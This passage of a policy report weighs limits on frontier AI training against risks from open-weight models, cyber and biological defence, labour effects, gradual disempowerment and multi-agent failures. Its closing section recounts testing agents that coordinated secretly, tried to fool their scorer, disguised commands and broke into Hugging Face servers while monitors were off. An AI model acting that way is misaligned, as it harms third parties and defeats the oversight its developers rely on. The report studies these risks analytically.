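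| Coaching a novice through making a virus | Mid-2025 models gave no clear help with the whole sequence; 2026 models are untested | Probably, if no public model can do it yet |
| Designing a new pathogen with an ordinary biologist | The International AI Safety Report expected this of future models in January 2025 | Yes, while the limit holds, if no model can do it yet |

The fourth row depends on how the agreement is designed, since a limit that bound only the leaders would let Zhipu and others catch up. A rule against publishing the most capable models would also help, even if training continued. Petropoulos and colleagues favour something similar, with stricter conditions for more capable models and, in some cases, access only for verified users. Governments have done little of this so far. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risks leaves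 out open-weight models.

The answers in the table could also change during a restraint. Loke and Casper note in The Wire China that researchers have improved open models' harmful abilities in biology and hacking with limited computing power. Some of that work would probably fall below 10²² FLOP, the level at which Scher and colleagues' agreement starts to require approval. People may also find better ways to use a model whose weights never change, by connecting it to other software or learning what to ask. A limit on training can therefore slow the growth of misuse without stopping it.

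Limits on frontier training can still prevent more harm in biology than in hacking. Public models can already carry out parts of a cyberattack on their own, and attackers can try again as often as they can afford. No one has shown that a public model can guide a novice through the laboratory work needed for a biological attack. Such an attack could also do far more harm, so even a modest chance that the next generation of models would enable a novice to carry one out is a serious reason to limit training.

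### What people gain from public models

AISI also lists benefits of open weights. Organisations can run a public model without sending their data to anyone, adapt it to their work and rely on it not to change or disappear. Petropoulos and colleagues add that startups, teachers and governments get tools they might otherwise not have. These benefits are hard to quantify. *Beyond the Binary* cites a 2024 estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national incomes in the long run, but that estimate covers ordinary software, and studies of open-weight AI are scarce.

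Wide access also helps safety research. Some work on how a model reaches its answers requires the weights, including part of AISI's research. Outsiders can check a public model without its developer's cooperation, so CAISI could run GLM-5.2 on its own servers and Anthropic could examine a competitor's product. By contrast, SaferAI had to abandon its hacking benchmark on a private model. Loke and Casper think the ability to check public models makes open weights a promising subject for cooperation between China and the United States, because neither country would have to trust the other's account of what a model can do.

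Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, goes further, arguing that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls that overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, while hospitals can't adapt that quickly.

With a training limit, researchers would lose only the stronger public models that would otherwise have been released. That loss would matter if the problems they want to study appear only in those models. They would still have GLM-5.2 and its successors, which, by CAISI's figures, are at least as capable as the best private models of late 2025.

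## Defenders who need better models than attackers have

Limits on frontier training would leave criminals every model they can already download and deny defenders the better models that companies would otherwise have built. A hospital whose attackers run GLM-5.3 wants its security team to have a stronger model. The team can have one as long as companies keep training better models, because private models stay several months ahead of public ones. If companies stop, public models catch up, and the hospital and its attackers have equally good tools. This objection is more serious than Free Beacon's complaint that limits come too late, because it implies that limits would do harm.

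### Why the biggest developers get there first

The case for relying on stronger models starts from the falling cost of training. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, note that training a model to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Chips had become cheaper for the work they do, and better algorithms needed less of that work. Pilz and colleagues write the performance p that a developer gets from an investment of i dollars as

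p = f(h(i))

where h converts dollars into computing operations and f converts operations into performance. Both functions improve over time, so the same money buys a better model each year.

As training gets cheaper, more developers can afford any given level of performance (the access effect), and the biggest spender's money also buys more performance (the performance effect). Suppose a dangerous capability appears at a performance of 100, and this year the biggest company reaches 100, a mid-sized firm 60 and a hobbyist 30. If everyone's performance rises by half each year, the mid-sized firm has the capability in two years and the hobbyist in three. By then the biggest company is above 330. The leaders therefore reach dangerous capabilities first, and Pilz and colleagues suggest that they use their stronger models to build defences, for example by finding software flaws before weaker models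 can exploit them.

The hobbyist's three-year wait depends on the assumption that everyone uses only models they trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that publishing a model's weights removes the wait. The hobbyist then gets the capability as soon as any developer publishes a model that has it.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time lag between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". During it, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare.

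Toner separates policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid. Governments can keep track of the frontier because few companies can afford to compete there. A fixed capability gets cheaper every year, so keeping it from everyone indefinitely would require increasingly intrusive controls. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land. She would rather use the buffer before a capability spreads to make attacks less damaging. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had proposed a similar shift towards reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread.

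Much of the preparation Toner has in mind needs no advanced AI. It includes training the people who run power and water systems, planning how to recover from a large cyberattack, and stockpiling protective equipment. She has heard people argue that a frontier model can defend against anything less advanced, and thinks this works to some extent in some cases. She also warns that the buffer could be too short, or that someone could find a technique that suddenly makes models that are already public much better at hacking.

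### Lag and time to fix

The value of a head start depends on how fast defenders can use it. Suppose attackers can download a model with a new capability L months after the capability appears at the frontier (the public lag), and defenders need D months from that same day to fix whatever it threatens. Defenders are then exposed for D − L months, or not at all if D is smaller than L.

| What defenders have to fix | D | Exposure if L is 4 | Exposure if L is 7 |
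|---|---|---|---|
| Software whose maker patches it quickly | 2 months | None | None |
| An old hospital system | 12 months | 8 months | 5 months |
| A missing vaccine | 36 months | 32 months | 29 months |

The two lags are the low and high ends of AISI's range for hacking, and the fixing times are illustrative. The same calculation covers Toner's two ways to lengthen the buffer. Slowing the spread of a capability raises L, and forecasting the capability earlier lets defenders start before it exists. A hospital that began work six months before the capability existed would be exposed for two months instead of eight.

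D has to include the time until people install the fix, because publishing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. Google found at least one group whose AI agent turns a newly released patch into a working attack without human help, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). Sometimes customers have to replace the equipment. In the same November week, the manufacturer SonicWall urged customers to replace an old generation of firewalls immediately, and the head of Deutsche Telekom's connected-devices business discussed how to secure machines that run for 20 years.

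Defenders can also lose their lead on a particular flaw. Help Net Security reports that a suspected Chinese espionage group exploited a flaw in VMware's vCenter, which companies use to manage their servers, for more than two months before a fix existed. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the security firm Calif published a Java flaw early because the details had leaked, a month after the same thing happened to its work on PHP. Oracle and the OpenJDK project issued fixes the same afternoon.

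### When both sides search harder

AI gives attackers and defenders the same ability to look for flaws, so it isn't obvious who gains when both get better at it. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, model this for zero days, meaning flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. Suppose a system has N flaws, the attacker finds a of them at random and the defender finds d. The defender misses a share (N − d)/N of all flaws, so the attacker can expect to hold

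a × (N − d)/N

zero days. With ten flaws, if each side finds one, the attacker expects 0.9 zero days. If each finds five, the figure rises to 2.5. If each finds all ten, it falls to zero. Better tools therefore help attackers at first and defenders later, once the defenders have found most of what there is to find.

The formula assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that automated tools may tend to find the same flaws, which would help defenders. There are now signs of such overlap. Hackaday reports that the maintainers of OpenSSH, the standard software for logging in to remote machines, have seen several cases in which a researcher independently found a bug that AI tools had already identified.

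The formula also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, which is a much bigger simplification. If defenders fix only half of what they find, the results change completely:

| Flaws each side finds, out of 10 | Flaws the attacker can use if defenders fix all they find | If defenders fix half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 |

In the last column, better searching never starts to favour the defenders. Every improvement helps the attacker, even though both sides improve equally.

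### What a freeze would take from defenders

The same numbers can test the objection to restraint. Suppose public models find five of the ten flaws, the best private model finds eight, and defenders fix everything they find. Attackers can then expect one usable flaw. If the frontier stays frozen until public models also find eight, attackers can expect 1.6. If private models had improved enough by then to find all ten, attackers would have none, so the objection is right in this case. But if defenders fix only half of what they find, attackers can expect 4.8 usable flaws with the freeze and 4 without it, so the stronger model makes little difference.

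The model also assumes a fixed number of flaws. In practice, a better AI model may exploit weaknesses that no earlier one could, which gives both attackers and defenders more to find. Under a freeze, the flaws that today's best AI model can exploit form a more or less settled list that defenders can work through.

Whether the frontier keeps moving matters most to slow defenders. Suppose a hospital needs 12 months to fix a system, and attackers get each new AI ability four months after defenders do. If the frontier stops today, defenders still get the full four-month head start on the best model's abilities. The hospital is exposed from month 4 to month 12 and then has caught up. If the frontier keeps moving and a new attack ability appears every six months, the hospital is exposed from month 4 to 12, from 10 to 18, from 16 to 24, and so on without a break. A company that patches in two months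 is safe in both cases because it finishes within each head start.

Other defensive work never ends. A program that watches a network for intruders has to beat the attacker's model on the day of the attack, no matter how long the defenders have had it. After a few months of a freeze, the defenders have lost their lead in models. They would still have more computing power. Pilz and colleagues point out that when better models no longer bring much benefit, large companies can still defend themselves by running more copies, or faster ones, than their opponents. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would still allow companies to run those copies while limiting how many chips anyone could hide. A bank also knows its own network better than an attacker does. These advantages probably make up for part of the lost lead, though nobody seems to have measured how much.

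All of this assumes that the limits also restrain the developers whose models attackers use. If a country outside the agreement trained a stronger hacking model, signatories would have to defend against it with weaker models. Pilz and colleagues think a pause probably works only while few developers have the capability in question, and that a long pause would need global coordination and strict oversight of computing power.

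### How defenders used Claude Mythos Preview

Project Glasswing is the largest trial so far of deliberately giving defenders a head start. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would give Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, and withhold it from the public. By 22 May these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The better model clearly helped them find flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

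Fixing flaws was slower, especially where volunteers maintain the code. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and of the 1,752 serious findings that it or outside firms checked, 90.6% were real. But of the 530 serious flaws it had reported to maintainers by May, only 75 had a patch. The average fix took two weeks, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report more slowly because they couldn't keep up. Anthropic noted that it was early in the 90 days researchers customarily allow before publishing a flaw.

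The backlog then grew. On 2 November, Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger of open-source flaws. Of these, 217 were marked as fixed, 15 more than eight weeks earlier. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) also reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports as not being vulnerabilities. The ledger probably understates the fixes, since Garrity traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic by other means, and the ledger does not cover what partners repaired in their own products.

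For those products, the evidence comes mostly from Anthropic. In October it claimed at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, based on a survey of some partners, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier had complained that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was withholding the details. His *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) also disputes that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models.

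Attackers have exploited only two of Garrity's 442 vulnerabilities. Defenders may have reached the rest first, or attackers may have had no use for them. Attackers exploit very few flaws in any case. Hackaday notes that about 200 of the roughly 95,000 catalogued this year are on the American government's list of those known to be exploited, so the two cases are little help in judging whether the head start worked.

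Companies that own their code moved much faster. Microsoft has shipped more than 5,100 security fixes this year, compared with an average of around 100 a month last year. Anthropic's business customers patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale. Much of this work therefore didn't need the restricted model. Defenders currently have more known flaws than they can repair, and a better model would mostly add to the backlog unless it also repaired flaws.

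AI can speed up repairs, but people still need to check them. Canonical now lets some customers of its Ubuntu operating system install AI-written security patches before its engineers have finished checking them, Help Net Security reports. The security companies 1Password and Veracode have shown that AI-written patches can introduce new flaws, according to The Hacker News.

Defenders also got very different head starts. The first 50 partners had about five months before GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits. Another 150 or so organisations, many of them in power, water and healthcare, joined on 2 June and had about three months, though organisations like these might need a year. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. In practice, most of them had only ordinary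 models to prepare with.

### Why biology is different

A software company can copy a finished patch to every customer, but a vaccine has to go through development, trials and manufacture, and then reach people one at a time. In Anthropic's July statement, Amodei warned that biological defence takes years, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for COVID-19 vaccines. If a vaccine takes three years, a four-month lag covers one-ninth of that time, and an eight-month lag would still leave 28 months of exposure.

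A better model doesn't necessarily speed up vaccine development, because trials and manufacturing take time however the vaccine was designed. Pilz and colleagues add that even a very good protein predictor may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone developed with a weaker one.

Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens for later research, but their general conditions for defence to win in the end suggest that it may not win against pathogens. Defenders must be able to stop any line of attack they fully cover, and must have enough resources to cover every line. A good vaccine comes close to stopping one known virus, but an attacker can pick or design another, and nobody can vaccinate against them all. They argue that missile defence probably fails for a similar reason, because defenders can't surround a ship with a solid wall of interceptors, so the attacker gains as both sides fire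 more. Broad-spectrum antivirals, protective equipment and disease monitoring offer more hope, since each works against many pathogens.

These measures, and the screening of synthetic DNA orders that Toner also mentions, depend more on money and political will than on better AI models. A freeze would therefore do little to hinder biological defenders. If it began before any model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, it would also lengthen their head start. A two-year freeze would reduce the exposure in the vaccine example from 32 months to eight, provided defenders began preparing at once and knew what to prepare for.

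### Exemptions for defensive models

Governments could try to keep the benefits of both policies by exempting models that signatories train for defence, but they may not need to in biology. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, a specialised model that predicts protein shapes, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train. That is a hundredth of the level at which Scher and colleagues' agreement starts to require approval. Vaccine researchers could keep building such tools under the cap, but so could someone who wanted to design a pathogen.

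Hacking is a harder case, because defenders need most of an attacker's skills. To repair a flaw, they first have to find it, and often have to show that it can be exploited. The Hacker News reports a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 hacking tasks under Anthropic's new system of access for vetted professionals. Safeguards blocked 46 tasks for users approved only for defensive work, but none for users approved to test clients' security by attacking it. For the second group, the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as without safeguards. These users therefore have a full attack tool, and only the vetting distinguishes them from criminals.

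Anthropic's scheme controls who may use a model that already exists. An exemption from a training limit would let someone train a stronger one, and companies or governments could abuse that exemption. A company could call almost any large training run defensive, because a model that is good at finding flaws is usually good at programming in general, and so useful for AI research. Inspectors who count chips can't see a run's purpose. A government could hand the model to its own hackers, and rivals who suspected this would demand exemptions of their own. If thieves stole the weights, the exemption would have given attackers an ability that would not otherwise have existed.

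Keeping the exempted model inside the laboratory doesn't solve this. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, warns that government review of public releases misses some of the most serious future risks, which may come from companies' internal use of their models. Inspectors would need to monitor how the developer used the model as well as who bought access to it.

A stricter exemption could put the model under joint supervision and release only its results, such as patches and reports of flaws. That would limit theft and misuse, but it wouldn't help during an attack, when defending a network requires the model itself. Signatories could also help defenders without an exemption, by giving hospitals and open-source maintainers more computing time on existing models and paying people to check the fixes. Given the backlog of repairs, this is probably the better use of money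 for now.

An exemption is easiest to justify when someone outside the agreement has built a stronger hacking model. Signatories could agree in advance that they may train up to that model's level once inspectors or a joint panel confirm that it exists. Even this rule gives a government that wants to resume training a reason to exaggerate what its rival has.

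## Risks that grow with the amount of AI in use

More computing time on existing models would help a hospital repair its software, an insurer replace its clerks, or a police force read more private messages. A training limit permits all three, since existing models stay in use.

Some AI risks would keep rising as people used more AI, even if nobody trained a better model. More people could lose work to AI, institutions could come to depend on it, governments could use it to watch more of their citizens, and failures could spread among AI systems that interact. Over time, people could lose much of their influence over the economy and the state. How quickly this happens depends largely on how much work people hand over to AI.

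### How much AI businesses use

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have recently used AI in any part of their work. The share saying yes rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 21.8% in late July 2026 and 24.6% in early October, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's table of the Bureau's results. An executive order then required the Bureau to call AI "Super Intelligence" in its questionnaire, as *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) explains. The new name doesn't seem to have confused many people, since the share on 1 November was 25.0%.

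Most American businesses are small, so these figures understate how many people work somewhere that uses AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that the 18% of firms that used AI last winter employed 32% of workers, and that use was much higher in knowledge-intensive industries than elsewhere. Willison calculates that use rose steadily among firms of every size between February and October. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share using AI rose from about 30% to 40.7%.

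Many firms that use AI use it very little. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of their firms used AI, the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Goldman Sachs surveyed small businesses that had been through its training programme and found that 86% used AI, but only 18% of those had fully built it into their core operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026).

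AI use could grow a lot without new models. Suppose all firms are the same size, and a quarter of them use AI for a tenth of the tasks it could do for them. That is 2.5% of the possible use. If three-quarters of firms used it for 40% of those tasks, the figure would be 30%, or 12 times as much.

### Young workers and the remote-work explanation

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from the payroll company ADP. Using its records, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month through June 2026 and found no widespread job losses. Employment in their sample had grown by about 6% since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It had grown by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, meaning those with the most tasks a language model could help with.

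Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Since 2022, their employment has fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grown by about 10% in the other three-fifths. Their employment in exposed jobs is now 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other jobs, a gap that was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them. Similarly, PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* reports that small businesses were about four times as likely to skip a hire as to lay someone off in response to AI.

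A cut in hiring takes years to have its full effect on employment. If young workers stay in entry-level jobs for four years and firms permanently cut entry-level hiring by 20%, employment in those jobs falls by 5% after one year, 10% after two and 20% after four, even if neither the models nor the firms' use of them changes after the cut. A training limit that began after the cut would not stop the rest of the decline.

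It is unclear how much of the gap is due to AI. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, think remote work explains more of it than AI does. Working from home makes beginners harder to supervise and slows their learning, so firms have reason to prefer experienced staff. The occupations that shifted to remote work are largely the ones exposed to AI (rank correlation 0.77), so a study that measures only one factor can attribute the other's effect to it.

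Lambert and Schindler examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in four English-speaking countries. Modeled separately, remote work and AI exposure each predicted a fall of around five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025, comparing occupations two standard deviations apart on that measure. With both in the same model, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply, often until it was indistinguishable from zero. Temple University economist Joshua Mask also found that new workers in occupations suited to remote work earn less, and he found no consistent harm from AI exposure, according to the university's *New Temple study suggests remote work not AI may be hurting young job seekers* (2026).

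Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation with Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell about 18 points relative to the least exposed fifth, and adjusting for remote work only reduced that gap to about 15 points. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation instead halved it to about 9 points. With all the adjustments together, the gap was 8 points, which could be due to chance. Lambert and Schindler studied the mix of new hires rather than employment, and their data ran only up to 2025.

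Remote work and AI may both have contributed. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* argues that remote work had already split junior jobs into routine tasks that a machine could take over. It notes that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, so AI can't have started it. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, not in those where AI helps people do the tasks themselves, and remote work doesn't obviously explain that pattern. AI probably accounts for some of the 19%, though we can't tell from these studies how much.

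Executives report much smaller effects. In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had not changed employment or productivity at their firms in the past three years. On average, those surveyed expected it to cut jobs by 0.7% over the next three. Any effects AI has had on jobs so far came from models that a training limit would leave in use.

### Institutions that need fewer people

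Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. About 60% of American national income goes to labour, and consumer spending, mostly funded by those wages, makes up about 70% of the economy. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If a whole society hands its work to AI, companies and governments have less reason to care what people want, even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks.

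Using more AI differs from hiring more staff because training a lawyer takes years, while another copy of a model needs only the computing power to run it. A firm that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to face the same pressure from rival states.

Dependence on AI can grow gradually. Suppose a benefits office gives its routine cases to a model and stops hiring caseworkers. Ten years later, the experienced caseworkers have retired and nobody there can process a claim by hand or tell when the model is wrong, so the office can't easily switch it off. Kulveit and colleagues describe a related effect that starts earlier. If people expect AI to take over a skill, fewer of them learn it, which makes the takeover more likely.

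Surveillance has always needed many people. If one officer can follow the messages of ten citizens, watching a million takes 100,000 officers, any of whom might refuse an order or talk to a journalist. A government with enough chips can have copies of a model read the messages instead, and they won't refuse if the government has downloaded the weights and removed the safeguards. More chips would let it watch more people. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could eventually let a state predict unrest and stop it, which would take away people's last means of resisting a bad government.

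Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that one institution can be relied on to correct another. If AI took most jobs, a government could tax the profits and pay everyone an income. But citizens would then depend for their living on a government that no longer needed their taxes. The paper compares this to states that live on oil revenue, which tend to respond less to their citizens.

The main weakness in the argument is that it is unclear how much of this could happen with today's models. Kulveit and colleagues say that it needs no sudden jump in ability, but they assume steady improvement until machines compete with people in almost every role. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technical progress. A training limit would interrupt that progress. The benefits office and the message-reading programme need little or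 no further progress, but an economy that can do without people probably needs a great deal.

### Failures among many agents

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes another way to lose control. Many AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, cause small disruptions that weaken society until one critical event causes a catastrophe. No single agent is responsible, so testing each model separately may not reveal the problem.

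Running more copies makes such failures more likely because the copies have more ways to affect one another. Ten agents can form 45 pairs, and 1,000 can form 499,500. Groups of agents can also do things nobody asked for, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 1,000 firms use agents to buy supplies, and each agent makes a serious error on one day in a hundred. If the errors are unrelated, about ten firms place bad orders on any given day, and their suppliers can cope. If all the firms run the same model and an unusual price triggers the error in every copy, nothing goes wrong for 99 days, and then all 1,000 firms place bad orders at once. The average number of errors is the same in both cases, but the second could empty warehouses across a country.

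A training limit could lower or raise this risk. Firms would have longer to learn a model's weaknesses before replacing it. But they might all settle on the same few models, which would make simultaneous errors more likely. If those models had public weights, no developer could correct a newly discovered flaw for everyone.

### Computing power moves from training to use

When a company stops training large models, it can use those chips to run more copies of existing ones. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) cites Amodei's estimate that the chips used to train a frontier model can run millions of copies of it afterwards. Under Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, a company that had used half its chips for training could double the number of copies it ran, while one that had used a tenth could increase it by only 11%.

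That increase could be partly temporary. Companies buy chips because they expect better models to earn more money, so a limit might reduce chip orders. After a few years, total computing power could be lower than it would have been without the limit. In the meantime, developers would have spare chips and would probably cut prices to get them used.

Companies could also use the freed computing power to get better answers from the same model. A model can spend longer reasoning, or try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. Researchers call this inference scaling. Ord gives a rule of thumb for comparing it with a larger training run, counting in powers of ten:

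effective training size = actual training size + 0.7 × increase in inference

A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual computing power per answer would have an effective size of 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. It would perform about as well as a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the most that Scher and colleagues would allow. In the research behind the rule, estimates of the 0.7 multiplier range from 0.5 to 1, so the equivalent training compute could be anywhere from 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ FLOP.

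In practice the gain is often smaller. Many methods reach a plateau where more computing power no longer improves the answer, and getting past it takes further research. Ord expects the most benefit on long tasks and on ones whose answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming. Since he wrote in early 2025, developers have trained their models to reason at length, so today's test scores probably already include part of the gain.

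If each answer takes 100 times as much computing power, the same chips can handle only a hundredth as many tasks. A company therefore has to choose between running more copies of a model and giving each copy more computing power. Many copies that each use little computing power are the bigger worry for job losses and mass surveillance, while more computing power per copy is the bigger worry for a few very hard tasks, such as planning a major cyberattack.

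A cap on training computation can't prevent either use. Ord says such caps are meant to regulate dangerous objects, but with inference scaling, the danger depends on how someone uses the object. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes an emerging view among researchers that training thresholds are still useful for a first screening but can't work alone.

### Do better models drive adoption?

Supporters of restraint could reply that businesses adopt AI because it keeps improving. If so, stopping progress at the frontier would also slow adoption. Scher and colleagues count mass unemployment among the risks that a halt would help reduce.

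The Census figures give this reply little support so far. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, firms expected last winter that 22% of them would be using AI within six months. By late July the share was 21.8%. Much stronger models had come out in the meantime, but adoption did not exceed the forecast. Some firms may have already expected better models when they made their forecasts, so this is only weak evidence.

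A stronger reason to doubt the reply is that adoption differs widely between firms that can buy the same models. In Willison's figures for October, 40.7% of the largest firms used AI, compared with 21.1% of firms with five to nine employees. Large firms have more staff who can set up the software and more routine work to give it. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 77% of small businesses said that more training and resources would help them, and they could get both without any new model.

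The reply is stronger over longer periods, because businesses will eventually use today's models for most of the tasks those models do well. After that, use can grow only if the models improve or become cheaper to run. Expectations also affect what people do now. A student who believes that AI will soon write all software may not learn to program, and a firm with the same belief may not hire new programmers. If a training limit looked likely to last, both might decide differently even before businesses had made full use of existing models.

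On the other hand, a limit could speed up adoption at first. Some firms probably put off rebuilding their systems around a model because they expect a better one within months. If they knew the best model would stay the best for years, they would have less reason to wait. A training limit would therefore probably do little to slow adoption in its first year or two, but would slow it more after that.

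### What needs a better model, and what to do about the rest

A rough division is possible between harm that wider use of today's models could cause and harm that would need better ones:

| Risk | Possible with today's models | Probably needs better models |
|---|---|---|
| Job losses | Firms hire fewer juniors for routine office work | AI replaces experienced staff in most occupations |
| Dependence in institutions | Offices lose the staff who could do the work by hand | Officials hand over decisions that take expert judgement |
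| Failures among agents | Many firms make the same mistake at once | Agents run whole industries with little human help |
| Surveillance | Governments read and sort messages on a mass scale | Governments predict protests and stop them in advance |
| Loss of human influence | People make a smaller share of everyday decisions | The economy and the state no longer need people |

Inference scaling could move some of these harms from the last column to the middle one, particularly for tasks whose answers are easy to check. The worst outcomes are still mostly in the last column, so a training limit reduces these risks, but it leaves in place the harms that people are likely to notice first.

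Preventing these harms would mean limiting how people use AI. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone trains a model that is dangerous to run, because once one exists, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which would require more invasive measures. To enforce a training cap, an inspector mainly has to find out whether a group of chips is training a model or running one. To stop a company from replacing its clerks, or a police force from reading messages, the inspector would need to know what the model was doing. That could mean looking at a hospital's patient records or a newspaper's unpublished stories.

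Limits on total computing power would be less intrusive, and they suit these risks better than they suit misuse. A criminal can run GLM-5.3 undetected on a handful of chips, but automating a country's offices would take far more chips. However, these limits would apply equally to cancer research and mass surveillance.

Governments can also act on the harms directly by paying firms to train beginners or by requiring public offices to keep enough staff to work without AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that governments start by measuring the problem, for example by tracking AI's share of national income and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. Scher and colleagues add that a halt would give world leaders time to work on unemployment and concentrated power, which they think will take years at least. But firms would keep adopting existing models during a halt.

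## Loss of control of AI systems

People lose control of an AI system when it acts against their wishes and they can't stop or correct it in time to prevent harm. If the incident is contained, they regain control by shutting the system down, and they repair the damage. The loss of control becomes an irreversible catastrophe if the system has gained so much computing power, money or influence that nobody can shut it down or undo what it has done.

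Some cases would fall in between. Copies of a model might spread across thousands of badly secured computers and return after each clean-up, as some computer viruses do, without taking over anything important. The gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe is a separate problem, because it can happen even if every system does what its owner asks.

Existing models have already caused contained incidents and could cause more even if training of new models were limited. How much such a limit would reduce the risk of losing control depends mainly on which models could cause irreversible incidents.

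### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented loss of control so far began with a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve hidden data, called the flag. On 8 July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on the test, some running on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on an unreleased research model. OpenAI meant them to work alone and without internet access.

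METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated what happened next. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), some of the tasks were impossible, which the test's developers hadn't realised. Agents stuck on these tasks found they could leave messages for one another in the service they used to install software. About 1,200 agents joined this improvised message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

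Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read a paper about the test and expected the automatic scorer to also check how they had obtained the flag. They spent the following days looking for ways to fool the scorer, and one agent sent hundreds of assignments to the others.

About 700 of the agents then attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that one agent had found working user credentials exposed on the public internet, and that the agents combined these with previously unknown flaws to gain administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers. METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI gives more weight to their search for solutions online. They gained nothing either way, because OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an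 agent had got its flag.

The agents also cooperated more than they were asked to, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents disguised their actions by making one command look like another, though only on a small scale. One agent called the attack "clearly unethical" and left. Another had doubts but carried on after a fellow agent posted a message telling it to go ahead.

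OpenAI did not notice until 19 July, although one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. In early July, security staff had rebuilt the software service after an outage, and the rebuild wiped an earlier message board that the people in charge didn't know about. The monitors that OpenAI runs on much of its other work were not running on this test. When OpenAI later applied its current monitors to the records, it found that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The company stopped the test, locked away the research model's weights and postponed some of its training.

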